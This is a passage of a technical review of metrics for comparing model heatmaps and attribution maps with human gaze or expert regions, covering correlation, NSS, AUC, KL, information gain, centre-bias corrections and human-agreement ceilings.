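Studies that compare models with people seldom use boundary or distance scores. Christian and colleagues rely mainly on rank correlation, and *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* reports five standard eye-movement metrics but not EMD. These studies blur the fixations, so a near miss gets some credit, but distance beyond the blurred area doesn't affect the score. Experts' outlines usually have no such margin. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) uses three scores, all based on whether highlighted pixels fall inside the experts' regions. A map just outside a region and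 one on the far side of the scan would both score zero. Such medical studies therefore reveal little about how many misses are near enough for a coarse grid to explain and how many are far enough away to suggest that the network used different evidence.

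## Comparing whole heatmaps without a threshold

Earth mover's distance compares two heatmaps without a threshold. Several other metrics do too, but they don't account for the distance between locations. Most of these come from eye-movement research, where the human reference is a set of fixations. Each ignores different features of a map.

In the formulas below, *P*ᵢ and *Q*ᵢ are the values of the model map and the human map at pixel *i*, and *T* is the number of pixels. μ and σ are a map's mean and standard deviation over all its pixels. Some metrics use only the model map's values at the *N* pixels that people fixated or that make up the evidence region.

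### Correlations and scores at fixated pixels

**Pearson correlation** measures how closely a straight line relates the values of the two maps:

*r* = Σ (*P*ᵢ − μ(*P*)) (*Q*ᵢ − μ(*Q*)) / (*T* σ(*P*) σ(*Q*))

The Pearson correlation between a model's heatmap and a human one stays the same when a constant is added to the model's map or the map is multiplied by a positive number. Missed evidence and false positives lower the correlation in the same way, so a low score doesn't show which occurred.

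**Spearman correlation** applies the Pearson formula to the ranks of the pixel values. Any rescaling that keeps the pixels in the same order, such as squaring positive values, leaves it unchanged. Every step in rank counts equally, so the order of near-zero background pixels matters as much as the order of pixels near the peak. Most of an image is background. If the evidence region fills 2% of the image, a map without ties that ranks every evidence pixel above every background pixel has a Spearman correlation of only 0.24 with the binary mask of that region. The human maps that Fel and colleagues and Christian and colleagues compared by rank correlation have many values rather than two, but the background still dominates the result.

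**Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS)** is the average value at the fixated pixels, in standard deviations above the map's mean:

NSS = (1/*N*) Σ (*P*ᵢ − μ(*P*)) / σ(*P*), summed over the fixated pixels

An NSS of 0 is chance level. NSS and Pearson correlation (*r*) are nearly the same measurement, and linear rescaling of a map changes neither. If the human reference is a region that fills a share *p* of the image, NSS equals *r* multiplied by √((1 − *p*)/*p*), so both metrics rank maps of that image in the same order. Bylinskii and colleagues consider it sufficient to report one of them.

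A few extreme values in a map can distort NSS when there are few fixations. In an image of 10,000 pixels, a map with one bright pixel and zeros elsewhere has an NSS of 20 if one of five fixations lands on that pixel. A map that evenly highlights 500 pixels, including all five fixated ones, has an NSS of 4.4.

**AUC** is the probability that an evidence pixel outranks a background pixel, so monotonic rescaling doesn't change it. False positives with low values also have little effect on it. Suppose a map gives all 200 evidence pixels of the running example a value of 1, half of the background a value of 0.3 and the rest 0. Its AUC is 1, because every evidence pixel outranks every background pixel. But only 12% of the map's total lies on the evidence, and its NSS is 4.4, compared with 7.0 if the whole background were 0.

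**Shuffled AUC** replaces the background pixels with pixels that people fixated in other images. People tend to look near the middle of any picture, so these pixels are mostly central, and a map that always highlights the middle scores about 0.5. But a model also loses credit for correctly predicting that people will look at the middle.

### Scores that treat maps as probabilities

The remaining three metrics divide each map by its sum, so that its values add up to 1. **Histogram intersection (SIM)** adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel:

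SIM = Σ min(*P*ᵢ, *Q*ᵢ) = 1 − ½ Σ |*P*ᵢ − *Q*ᵢ|

It is the share of the two maps' mass that coincides. **Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL)** measures how much information is lost when the model map stands in for the human map:

KL = Σ *Q*ᵢ log(*Q*ᵢ / *P*ᵢ)

A perfect match scores 0, and there is no upper limit. If the model map is zero at a pixel where the human map isn't, KL is infinite, so researchers add a tiny constant to the map. **Information gain** compares the model map with a baseline map *B*, usually a map of where people look regardless of the image:

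Information gain = (1/*N*) Σ (log₂ *P*ᵢ − log₂ *B*ᵢ), summed over the fixated pixels

Information gain is measured in bits per fixation. One bit means that the model gave the fixations, on average, twice the probability that the baseline did. Apart from the choice of logarithm and the use of raw fixations, information gain is the baseline's KL minus the model's. Multiplying every pixel by a constant doesn't change SIM, KL or information gain, but adding a constant to every pixel changes all three.

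A difference in bits means the same thing anywhere on the scale, so researchers can calculate what share of the available information a model captures. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2014) calculated this share in *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* in response to claims that models of eye movements were approaching the limit set by differences between people. A map built from people's fixations on the same image carried 1.20 bits more than one built from fixations on other images. The best model captured 34% of that difference.

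### What the metrics ignore

Raising every value of the wide Gaussian heatmap from the threshold example to the fourth power gives the narrow one, so comparing their scores shows what each metric ignores. The table compares each map with the disc-shaped evidence region. The baseline for information gain is a uniform map.

| Metric | What it ignores | Narrow map | Wide map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Linear rescaling | 0.90 | 0.71 |
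| Spearman correlation | Monotonic rescaling | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| NSS | Linear rescaling | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| AUC | Monotonic rescaling, most low-valued false positives | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SIM | Multiplication by a constant | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| KL (lower is better) | Multiplication by a constant | 0.37 | 1.23 |
| Information gain (bits) | Multiplication by a constant | 4.5 | 3.2 |

Shuffled AUC would also be equal for the two maps. The narrow map scores better on every metric that uses the values themselves, but this difference is meaningful only if the heatmap method gives the values a meaning beyond their order.

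Until September 2014, the MIT Saliency Benchmark, a public ranking of models that predict fixations, gave every submitted map the same distribution of values before scoring it. This raised some models' scores and lowered others', and the organisers stopped doing it.

### The running example

Here are the scores of the two thresholded maps, treated as heatmaps with values of 0 and 1.

| Metric | Map A | Map B |
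|---|---|---|
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| NSS | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| SIM | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| KL (lower is better) | 15.0 | 0.9 |
| Information gain over a uniform map (bits) | −16.0 | 4.3 |

A is better on NSS, SIM and the correlations (which equal the MCC here), while B is better on AUC, which equals balanced accuracy here. B also leads on KL and information gain, and the gap is very large because A is zero on half of the evidence.

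Every pixel A highlights is evidence, but KL ranks A far below a uniform map, which carries no information and has a KL of 3.9. A's score mostly reflects the added constant, which is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ here, as in the MIT benchmark. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, A's KL would match the uniform map's, and B's would not change. Mixing A with a uniform map removes the zeros and lowers A's KL to 2.3 at best.

### Deleting pixels from a perfect map

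When Bylinskii and colleagues deleted above-average pixels from people's fixation maps, the metrics differed widely in their sensitivity to the missing evidence. The table gives each metric's loss as a percentage of the difference between the best attainable score and a uniform map's score.

| Pixels deleted | Pearson | NSS | AUC | SIM | Information gain | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 19% | 17% | 33% | 114% | 122% |
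| 50% | 30% | 34% | 36% | 61% | 237% | 270% |
| 75% | 50% | 52% | 60% | 82% | 352% | 391% |

A map that is right about three-quarters of the salient pixels therefore scores worse than a uniform map on KL and information gain. Many model maps contain zeros by design. Grad-CAM, for example, sets all negative values to zero. A poor KL score for such a map may only mean that the zeros weren't replaced with small positive values before scoring.

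When the team compared how the metrics ranked models, Pearson correlation, NSS and SIM agreed closely with AUC and earth mover's distance. KL and information gain agreed closely with each other but much less with these five, because of how they treat zeros. Shuffled AUC also differed from the others, because it penalises models that predict more fixations near the middle of the image. An earlier comparison on another dataset also found that KL and shuffled AUC differed most from the other metrics.

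These correlations depend on the models that researchers had submitted by then as well as on the metrics. Bylinskii and colleagues note that the rankings agree much more once every model has been adjusted for the image centre, blur and scale. They recommend Pearson correlation or NSS for maps that aren't probabilities, and KL and information gain for models that predict probabilities.

### One model, several maps

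Matthias Kümmerer and his co-workers argue in *Information-theoretic model comparison unifies saliency metrics* (2015) that much of the disagreement is avoidable. In their view, metrics and models conflict mainly because they are based on different definitions of what a heatmap should contain. Scoring the same map on all the metrics then penalises a model for having the wrong kind of map for some of them.

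Suppose an image contains only two places to look, and people choose the left one 80% of the time. A map with 0.8 on the left and 0.2 on the right matches this exactly. If the human reference is a single unblurred fixation, that map has an expected SIM of 0.68. A map with everything on the left has a higher expected SIM, 0.80, but its information gain is minus infinity because people sometimes look at the right one. Both maps have the same AUC. Even someone who knew exactly how often people look at each place would have to choose which metric to score well on.

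*Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* removes this choice by treating the model and the map as separate things. The model is a probability density, which gives the chance of a fixation at each pixel. From that density, the researcher derives the map with the highest expected score on each metric:

- For **AUC**, it is the density itself or any monotonic rescaling of it. Given one fixated pixel and one random pixel, the best guess is that the fixated one has the higher density.
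- For **shuffled AUC**, it is the density divided by the density of fixations across all images, since the competing pixels come from those fixations.
- For **NSS**, it is the density. The expected score is the sum of each pixel's probability times its normalised map value, which is largest when the two rise and fall together.
- For **information gain**, it is again the density, because the expected logarithm of the probability assigned to a fixation is highest when the assigned probabilities are the true ones.
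- For **Pearson correlation** and **KL**, it is the density blurred with the Gaussian used for the human map. This is the average human map that the model predicts. For Pearson correlation the result is approximate but very close.
- For **SIM**, there is no formula, so the researcher searches for the best map numerically. With few fixations per image, the best map is sparser, as in the example of the two places.

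None of these steps retrains the model or uses the test fixations. To show how much the choice of map matters, the paper drew 1,000 sets of 100 fixations from a known density and scored the maps derived from that density. The map for AUC had an AUC of 0.897 and a Pearson correlation of 0.68, while the blurred map scored 0.892 and 0.94. Both maps came from the true density, so the gap in correlation does not reflect how well the model predicts where people look.

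The choice of map also reversed a comparison between real models. The paper scored six models on 1,003 photographs, after converting the five that didn't already predict probabilities into models that did. The table compares the best two.

| | SalGAN, density | DeepGaze II, density | SalGAN, metric's own map | DeepGaze II, metric's own map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.749 | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.807 |
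| SIM | 0.644 | 0.634 | 0.655 | 0.685 |
| KL (lower is better) | 0.483 | 0.489 | 0.463 | 0.386 |
| NSS | 2.22 | 2.49 | 2.22 | 2.49 |

When each model's density was used as its map for every metric, SalGAN led on three metrics and DeepGaze II on the other four. With a separate map for each metric, DeepGaze II led on all seven.

The paper also warns against judging models by how their heatmaps look. Heatmaps from different models for the same metric were more alike than heatmaps from one model for different metrics.

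### Disagreement that remains

*Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* reports that all the rankings agree once each metric has its own map. The one exception in its results is that the model eDN beats BMS on six metrics but trails it on SIM, 0.5717 to 0.5721. That difference hardly matters, and the rankings of the six models still agree much better than they did with the original maps.

*DeepGaze IIE* (2021) adopted the method, as did the MIT benchmark's successor, the *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark* (Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues). The new benchmark derives a separate map for each metric if a model predicts probabilities, but it scores ordinary heatmaps as submitted, so their ranking can still depend on the metric. Of the six earlier models that *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025) lists for the benchmark's main dataset, Clueify ranks second on AUC and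 last on NSS, Pearson correlation, SIM and KL.

The shape of Clueify's map is a likely cause. Its scores on those four metrics are 1.49, 0.58, 0.48 and 0.89. DeepGaze II had similar scores (1.33, 0.54, 0.46 and 0.92) when *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* used its AUC map for every metric, on a different set of photographs. With maps suited to each metric, DeepGaze II was the best of the six models compared. Clueify's NSS may well understate how well it can predict where people look.

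In the 2025 results for the CAT2000 dataset, the model UNISAL beats the model ICF on information gain, AUC and shuffled AUC, while ICF beats UNISAL on NSS, Pearson correlation, SIM and KL. A mismatched map is a less likely explanation here, because UNISAL predicts probabilities and ICF, which has an information gain score, probably does too. But each derived map is the best one for its metric only if the model's density is correct. When two densities are wrong in different ways, metrics can still rank the models differently.

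Scores also depend on how a metric is implemented. The MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark counts repeated fixations on one pixel separately, whereas the old benchmark counted them once. It no longer shifts each map's lowest value to zero before computing SIM, or adds random noise to break ties in AUC. Bylinskii and colleagues point out that KL has two different versions. One compares the maps pixel by pixel, and the other compares the distribution of model values at fixated pixels with the distribution elsewhere. Storing DeepGaze II's density with 256 levels of grey lowered its AUC by 0.004, because many small values became ties, and this drop is larger than the gap between several neighbouring models on the benchmark.

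### Blurring either map

The width of the blur that researchers apply to fixations can decide which model scores higher. Suppose people look at a single place, and two models produce Gaussian heatmaps that peak there, one with a standard deviation of 6 pixels and the other with 12. The map whose width equals that of the researcher's blur matches the human map perfectly. The other map has a Pearson correlation of 0.80 and a SIM of 0.53. Its KL is 1.61 if it is too narrow but only 0.64 if it is too wide, because a narrow map has very low values where the human map still has some mass.

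Bylinskii and colleagues ran a similar test and found that SIM fell more steeply than the other metrics when the blur widths differed. In July 2023, the organisers of the MIT/Tübingen benchmark discovered that they had blurred the CAT2000 fixations with a different width from the one supplied with the data. They corrected the width and rescored all the models, which changed their Pearson correlation, SIM and KL scores. NSS, AUC and information gain use unblurred fixations, so the width of the human blur doesn't affect them.

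No single blur width is right for all data. When Kümmerer and colleagues fitted the blur in their 2025 model to five datasets, DAEMONS needed a much smaller blur than the other four.

Blurring a model's density map can raise one score and lower another. For DeepGaze II, it raised the Pearson correlation from 0.73 to 0.81 but lowered NSS from 2.49 to 2.33. For AIM, the weakest of the six models, it raised both scores, which suggests that AIM's original density map was too sharp.

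Blur can reverse even the result with the largest gap in the running example. If the researcher blurs Maps A and B with a standard deviation of 5 pixels and leaves the human region unblurred, A's KL falls from 15.0 to about 1.05 and B's rises from 0.92 to about 1.11, so A now scores slightly better. The blur moves some of A's mass onto the half of the evidence that A missed, and some of B's mass farther from the evidence.

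Smooth class activation maps tend to score better than speckled gradient maps on Pearson correlation, SIM and KL when the human map is widely blurred, even if both highlight the same places. A study comparing the two can blur both to the same width and repeat the comparison at several widths. If the ranking changes with the width, it at least partly reflects how smooth the maps are.

### Why the remedy rarely suits attribution maps

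Deriving a separate map for each metric requires a model that predicts where people will look. Most model maps in alignment studies are attribution maps, which record influence on the model's output. Dividing such a map by its sum makes its values add up to 1, but Bylinskii and colleagues stress that this doesn't make them predicted probabilities. A zero in a Grad-CAM map means only that the location did not support the answer, while a zero in a predicted density means that no one will look there. Attention weights already add up to 1, but a weight of 0.01 means that a patch supplied 1% of the mixture the model used, not that it will attract 1% of fixations.

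Researchers can convert an ordinary heatmap into a density, as Kümmerer and colleagues did in a 2014 paper. They put all of a model's maps on a common scale from 0 to 1, passed the values through a rising curve made of straight segments, and multiplied the result by a second curve that depends on the distance from the image centre. They also allowed for blur, and chose all the settings to maximise the probability of the observed fixations.

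This is fair when the aim is to predict fixations, but in a study of shared evidence it adds human data to the map. In the same paper, a map built only from fixations on other images captured 42% of the information in people's fixations. A classifier's heatmap could gain much of that from the centre curve, whatever the network had learned. Fitting only the rising curve, on separate images, is easier to defend because it can't change how the pixels are ranked. The result is still an upper limit on agreement, just as when researchers tune a threshold to human boxes.

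Negative values are a further problem, since a probability can't be negative. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* subtracts a map's lowest value from every pixel if that value is below zero. This is harmless for most fixation models, but some attribution methods routinely produce negative values. If Map A had one stray background pixel at −1, the subtraction would raise the whole background. Map A's SIM would fall from 0.50 to 0.03, but its KL would improve from 15.0 to 3.6 and its NSS would stay at 4.9.

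The safer metric for an attribution map is one that ignores arbitrary properties of its values. If only the order of the values is meaningful, AUC and Spearman correlation are suitable, although neither can show how concentrated a map is. If the differences between values are also meaningful, as they are for attention weights, Pearson correlation and NSS use them without treating locations with a value of zero as impossible.

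*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) reports one metric of each type for a large vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. The human maps come from the experiment in which people sharpened parts of a blurred image to answer a question. Shen averaged the maps of at least three people for each question and computed NSS over the top 5% of the averaged map, so this version of NSS does apply a threshold to the human map.

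| Method | NSS | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 |
| TMME, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 |
| Raw attention | 0.485 | 0.015 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.020 |

GLIMPSE, the paper's own method, scores highest on both metrics, so the paper's main claim doesn't depend on the choice of metric, but the comparison between raw attention and Grad-CAM does. Raw attention has almost twice Grad-CAM's NSS, but their Spearman correlations are both near zero and differ by less than their margins of error. Raw attention's NSS is also fairly close to that of TMME, which combines attention with gradients, but its Spearman correlation is less than a tenth of TMME's. This may be because raw attention has high values at some of the places people cared about most, while the order of its values over the rest of the image is close to random.

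## Chance, the image centre and human agreement as points of comparison

To judge from an agreement score whether a model is aligned with people, a researcher needs to know what a random map, a map that ignores the image and another person would have scored. GLIMPSE's Spearman correlation of 0.250 is close to the averages Christian and colleagues found when they correlated the gaze maps of pairs of people doing the same task on the same image, which were 0.272 for one task and 0.248 for the other. An IoU of 0.40 is a higher number, but a map that highlights the entire image also scores 0.40 when the evidence fills 40% of the image.

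### Chance

Suppose a map highlights a share *a* of the image, the evidence fills a share *p*, and their positions are unrelated. On average, the map then covers a share *a* of the evidence, so the overlap is *ap* of the image. Together the two regions fill *a* + *p* − *ap*, since adding their sizes counts the overlap twice. Dividing one by the other gives

chance IoU ≈ *ap* / (*a* + *p* − *ap*)

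In the running example, Map B highlights 5% of the image and the evidence fills 2%, so the IoU expected by chance is 0.014, far below B's actual IoU of 0.40. If both regions fill 40% of the image, chance is 0.25. The REFLACX radiologists' ellipses for pulmonary oedema also had an average IoU of 0.25 in the first round, so whether they agreed better than chance depends on how large the ellipses were. Under this formula, a map with no information about the evidence scores higher on average the more of the image it highlights, up to a score of *p* when it highlights the whole image (*a* = 1).

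The formula underestimates chance when the evidence lies near the centre, because a solid region that must fit inside the frame covers the centre more often than the edges. If B's rectangle is equally likely to land anywhere in the frame and the evidence is in the centre, the average IoU is 0.028, twice the formula's value. About four in five placements miss the evidence. Researchers can avoid the approximation by scoring each model map against the evidence regions of other images, which keeps the map's size, shape and usual position.

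The chance score also differs between metrics. It is 0.5 for AUC, 0 for NSS and correlations, and roughly *p* for the pointing game. For SIM, it depends on the data. A uniform map scored 0.33 in the data of Bylinskii and colleagues, so a SIM of 0.40 there would be only slightly better than chance.

### The pull of the image centre

People look near the middle of almost any picture, which is called *centre bias*. Photographers put their subjects there, and viewers tend to look there first. Experiments can add to the bias by starting each trial with a dot in the middle of the screen. A blob in the middle of every image therefore predicts gaze fairly well, even though it ignores what the image shows. Bylinskii and colleagues compared such a blob with several other simple predictors.

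| Predictor | SIM | Pearson | NSS | AUC | Shuffled AUC | KL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many observers (estimate) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0 |
| One observer | 0.38 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 6.19 |
| Centre blob | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 1.24 |
| Fixation map from another image | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 6.12 |
| Uniform map | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.09 |

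The metric determines whether the centre blob or one person better predicts where everyone else looks. The blob does better on SIM (0.45 against 0.38) and KL, and the person does better on Pearson correlation (0.53 against 0.38), NSS (1.65 against 0.92) and both versions of AUC. One person makes few fixations and so misses many places where others looked, which SIM and KL penalise heavily. A model that scored between the two would be better than the person but worse than the blob on SIM (at 0.42, for example), and the reverse on Pearson correlation (at 0.45).

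Models can favour the centre too. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models of the CLIP family on photographs of two objects. OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 chose the answer naming both objects 65.7% of the time when the smaller object was near the middle and 10.5% when it was off to the side or below. Accuracy was also lower away from the centre in artificial images where the object's size stayed the same. In the models examined more closely, the token that summarises the image gave most of its attention to the central region, even when other tokens attended to objects near the edge. An attention map from that token could match human gaze because both favour the middle, even if the model missed what people saw elsewhere.

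### Three ways to correct for the centre

**Shuffled AUC** removes the centre blob's advantage but can overcorrect. Its comparison pixels come from fixations on other images, which tend to be near the centre. If an image's only subject is also in the middle, a map that correctly highlights it scores close to chance. Bylinskii and colleagues estimate that the highest attainable score is 0.81, compared with 0.92 for ordinary AUC.

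**Partial correlation** removes the part of the agreement that both maps share with a centre map. If *r* is the correlation between the model map and the human map, *u* the correlation between the model map and the centre map, and *v* the correlation between the human map and the centre map, then

partial correlation = (*r* − *uv*) / √((1 − *u*²)(1 − *v*²))

Suppose two models' maps both correlate at 0.40 with the human map, which itself correlates at 0.50 with the centre map. The first model's map correlates at 0.70 with the centre map, and the second's at 0.10. Controlling for the centre map, their partial correlations with the human map are 0.08 and 0.41. The raw scores are equal, but nearly all of the first model's agreement with the human map comes from their shared correlation with the centre map.

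Christian and colleagues used the rank version of this formula. For each image, their centre map was the average of people's fixations on the other 199 images. They applied the same correction to the agreement between people, so that model and human scores would be comparable. Human agreement fell from 0.272 to 0.237 in one task and from 0.248 to 0.203 in the other. The correction can greatly lower the score of a map that mostly marks the middle. GBVS, an older model based on contrast, dropped from 92% to 21% of human agreement in one task.

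**Information gain over a centre baseline** measures only what a model predicts beyond the centre. Kümmerer and colleagues reported that the best model of 2014 captured 34% of the available information by this measure, and 62% when measured from a uniform map. Many of the models did worse than the centre baseline until the researchers added a centre bias to them.

Information gain and shuffled AUC treat centre bias in opposite ways. Information gain assumes that a model's map includes the centre bias and penalises a map without it, whereas shuffled AUC penalises a map with it. If a researcher scores the same map on both metrics, one of them will penalise it. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* recommends using a separate map for each metric to avoid this.

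Another approach avoids centre maps by changing the task. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked two models to list the places they would look in 4,887 photographs, either to find a named object or to memorise the scene. Separate groups of people had done each task with the same photographs. When the object was absent, the search maps of one model, Qwen, correlated at 0.45 with the fixations of people searching and at 0.19 with those of people memorising. People favoured the centre in both tasks, so a map that only marked the middle should have matched both groups about equally well.

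The comparison is weaker for the memorising task. Qwen's memorising maps correlated at 0.48 with those of people memorising and 0.35 with those of people searching, but the models did favour the centre in this task. If people looked at the middle more when memorising than when searching, centre bias could explain part of that difference. Comparing tasks also doesn't count agreement on places that matter in both.

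### Whether the centre should count as agreement

The main objection to these corrections is that looking at the centre is part of how people view images. Bylinskii and colleagues argue that discounting centre bias entirely may be a mistake if the aim is to predict natural viewing. A designer who wants to know whether visitors will notice a button needs to know where they will look, whatever the reason, so a map that leaves out centre bias would be a worse guide.

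The objection is weaker when the claim is that a model and people use the same evidence. If people would have looked at the middle of any picture, looking there doesn't show that they used what was there. But the middle often does contain the evidence, because photographers put it there. When a model and a person both rely on a face in the centre of a portrait, they really do agree, and all three corrections remove some of that agreement. A corrected score is therefore a conservative estimate of shared evidence. Reporting it alongside the raw score, which also includes shared habit, shows how much of the agreement could come from habit alone.

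The right baseline also depends on the kind of human reference. Outlines on chest X-rays follow anatomy, and the heart is in roughly the same place on every film. An average of the outlines of the same finding on other films would therefore be a harder baseline to beat than a blob at the image centre, as Fel and colleagues' average click map was for photographs.

### Rankings before and after correction

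*Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) recorded the gaze of 2,993 American adults through their webcams as they looked at news photographs from a set of 83. It scored six models and a centre map with both ordinary and shuffled AUC. Four of the models are deep networks trained on records of human attention, and two are older detectors that respond to image features such as contrast. The last row of the table gives the results for a map built from other people's gaze on the same image.

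| Predictor | Raw AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Centre map | 0.715 | 0.502 |
| DeepGazeIIE | 0.692 | 0.534 |
| TranSalNet-Dense | 0.689 | 0.541 |
| TranSalNet-Res | 0.688 | 0.540 |
| UNISAL | 0.681 | 0.543 |
| Spectral Residual | 0.563 | 0.522 |
| Fine-Grained | 0.549 | 0.513 |
| Other viewers of the image | 0.735 | 0.547 |

The centre map scores higher than every model on raw AUC but lower than every model on the corrected score. Raw AUC alone could therefore lead readers to conclude that the networks are no better than the centre map. With the correction, the networks come close to the map built from other viewers. The correction also moves DeepGazeIIE from first to last of the four networks and UNISAL from last to first, though the gaps between them are small.

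Webcam gaze measurements had a median error of 3.72 degrees, compared with 0.76 in the laboratory. This error doesn't seem to explain the centre map's lead, which remained among the tenth of viewers with the most precise recordings. On a laboratory dataset, all four networks already beat the centre map on raw AUC, by 0.050 to 0.077. However, DeepGazeIIE and the two TranSalNet models had trained on that dataset, so their lead may be too large.

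*Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) studies models with *hard attention*, which see only a small patch of an image at a time and have to choose where to look next. Pan and colleagues trained the models to classify small pictures using 12 looks per picture, without showing them human gaze. They varied the size of the patch and how much of the area around it the model also saw in blurred form, then compared the models' sequences of looks with people's on 9,116 test pictures.

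The study used NSS, AUC and two metrics that compare sequences, ScanMatch and dynamic time warping (DTW). DTW lines up two sequences and measures the distance between them, so a lower score means a closer match. Always looking at the centre gave a DTW distance of 702, compared with 2,024 for always looking at a corner. The best model scored 784, so no model did better than the centre on this metric.

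The corrected score changes which model looks most human. It rescales each of four metrics, subtracts the score that always looking at the image centre would get, averages the results and adds a small bonus for human-like movement.

| Model | DTW (lower is better) | AUC | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-pixel patch, wide surroundings | 784 | 0.653 | 0.011 |
| 12-pixel patch, no surroundings | 917 | 0.690 | 0.026 |
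| 8-pixel patch, moderate surroundings | 836 | 0.681 | 0.029 |

The first model is best on DTW and ScanMatch, the second on AUC, and the third on the corrected score. The third model leads there because the corrected score averages four metrics that rank the models differently and includes a movement bonus. Subtracting the centre's score can't have changed the order, because it takes the same amount from every model. Shuffled AUC and partial correlation remove an amount that depends on how much each model's own map favours the centre, so they can affect the ranking.

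The movement bonus also affects whether a model appears to beat the centre. For a model with a 6-pixel patch and wide surroundings, the four rescaled scores average about 0.04 below the centre's, and the bonus raises the total to 0.016. The winning model leads the runner-up by only 0.003, and the main comparison used a single random seed. The study is good evidence that always looking at the centre scores well on common metrics, but weak evidence about which model is most human-like.

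### How much people agree with each other

Researchers estimate the human ceiling by using some people's data to predict other people's, and the result depends heavily on how many people are in each group.

Suppose 20 people view an image, and each person's map is a shared pattern plus individual variation. Any two people's maps correlate at *r* = 0.25, and a model's map correlates at 0.20 with each person's. Averaging the maps of *k* people cancels some of the individual variation, so the averaged map's correlation with any other map is √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)) times that of a single person's map.

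| Comparison between people | People's score | Model's score in the same role | Model as a share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person predicts another | 0.25 | 0.20 | 80% |
| One person predicts the average of the other 19 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 80% |
| The average of 19 predicts the remaining person | 0.46 | 0.20 | 43% |
| The average of ten predicts the average of the other ten | 0.77 | 0.35 | 46% |
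| One infinitely large group predicts another | 1.00 | 0.40 | 40% |

The same model reaches between 40% and 80% of human agreement, depending on the row. The percentage shows how the model compares with an individual when one person makes the prediction, and how much of the shared pattern the model captures when a group does. One person's score isn't a ceiling, because a perfect map of the shared pattern would correlate at 0.50 with each individual and reach 200% of the human score in the first row.

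Christian and colleagues' main results compare one person with another, so the 81–89% figure for their LSTM models doesn't mean the models capture 81–89% of what people share. For their five additional metrics, they instead split the participants into random halves 20 times and used one half's average map to predict the other's. Bylinskii and colleagues used data from groups of 1 to 19 people to predict data from other groups of the same size, then fitted a curve to estimate the score for infinitely many observers. The "upper bound" in Pan and colleagues' study compares each person's sequence of looks with itself, so it is a perfect score, not a measure of agreement between people.

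Sirotkina's data show the same effect in practice. On 35 of the news photographs, a map built from one viewer predicted new viewers with a shuffled AUC of 0.517. Maps built from 8 and 256 viewers scored 0.533 and 0.550. DeepGazeIIE scored 0.536 and the centre map 0.502. DeepGazeIIE's gain over the centre map is therefore more than twice that of one viewer, about 110% of that of 8 viewers and 71% of that of 256.

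Percentages also depend on whether the researcher subtracts chance first. In Bylinskii and colleagues' data, one observer's AUC of 0.80 is 87% of the limit of 0.92. Subtracting the chance level of 0.5 from both, as Christian and colleagues do for AUC, lowers this to 71%.

Even when the people being compared stay the same, the ceiling depends on how researchers turn fixations into a map. *Raising the Ceiling* (Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer, 2026) predicted each person's fixations from everyone else's. Its method blurs less where fixations cluster and more where they are sparse, and fits the settings to each image. It also mixes in a centre map, a uniform map and the predictions of DeepGaze MSDB, a leading model of eye movements.

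On the COCO-Freeview benchmark, DeepGaze MSDB has an information gain of 1.07 bits per fixation. This is 123% of the old human-agreement ceiling of 0.87 bits, but 94% of the new ceiling of 1.14 bits. On a set of videos, the best model's share of the ceiling, measured relative to a uniform map, fell from 96% to 63%.

The new ceiling combines other people's fixations with the predictions of the model it is used to judge. Agrawal and colleagues reply that the model contributes only what it learned from other images and has no access to the fixations it has to predict. That answers the concern about leaked data, but the mixture can rely on DeepGaze MSDB wherever other people's fixations predict poorly, so it is unlikely to score much below the model. The model's now scoring below the ceiling is therefore weak evidence that people agree with each other more than they agree with the model. The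 adaptive blur does not have this problem, and it raised the estimate substantially on its own.

A ceiling can also be too high if researchers pool everyone's fixations into one map and score that map on the same fixations, because each fixation then helps to predict itself. Agrawal and colleagues found that this inflated the ceiling by 0.30 to 0.35 bits per fixation on one dataset, about as much as their new method had raised it.

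## Testing whether a conclusion survives a change of metric

Statisticians use *multiverse analysis* to test whether a conclusion depends on how the data are analysed. They run every defensible version of the analysis and report how many support the conclusion. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had AI agents do this for ten published management studies. One agent listed the possible choices, and another discarded the invalid ones before any estimates were computed. Depending on the study and outcome, 22% to 100% of the remaining versions kept the direction of the published effect, but at most 78% also kept its statistical significance.

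The same approach works for agreement scores. The first four steps come before the researcher has seen any scores.

1. State the claim in words, naming the models, the human reference and the property compared.
2. List the metrics that could measure that property. Drop those that answer another question, and write down why.
3. Check the remaining metrics on maps whose correct order is known.
4. Fix the range of thresholds, the way of averaging and the result that would count as a reversal.
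5. Score the models under every remaining metric and threshold, along with a centre baseline, a map from another image and other people.
6. Report all the scores, including those that count against the claim.

### Wording the claim

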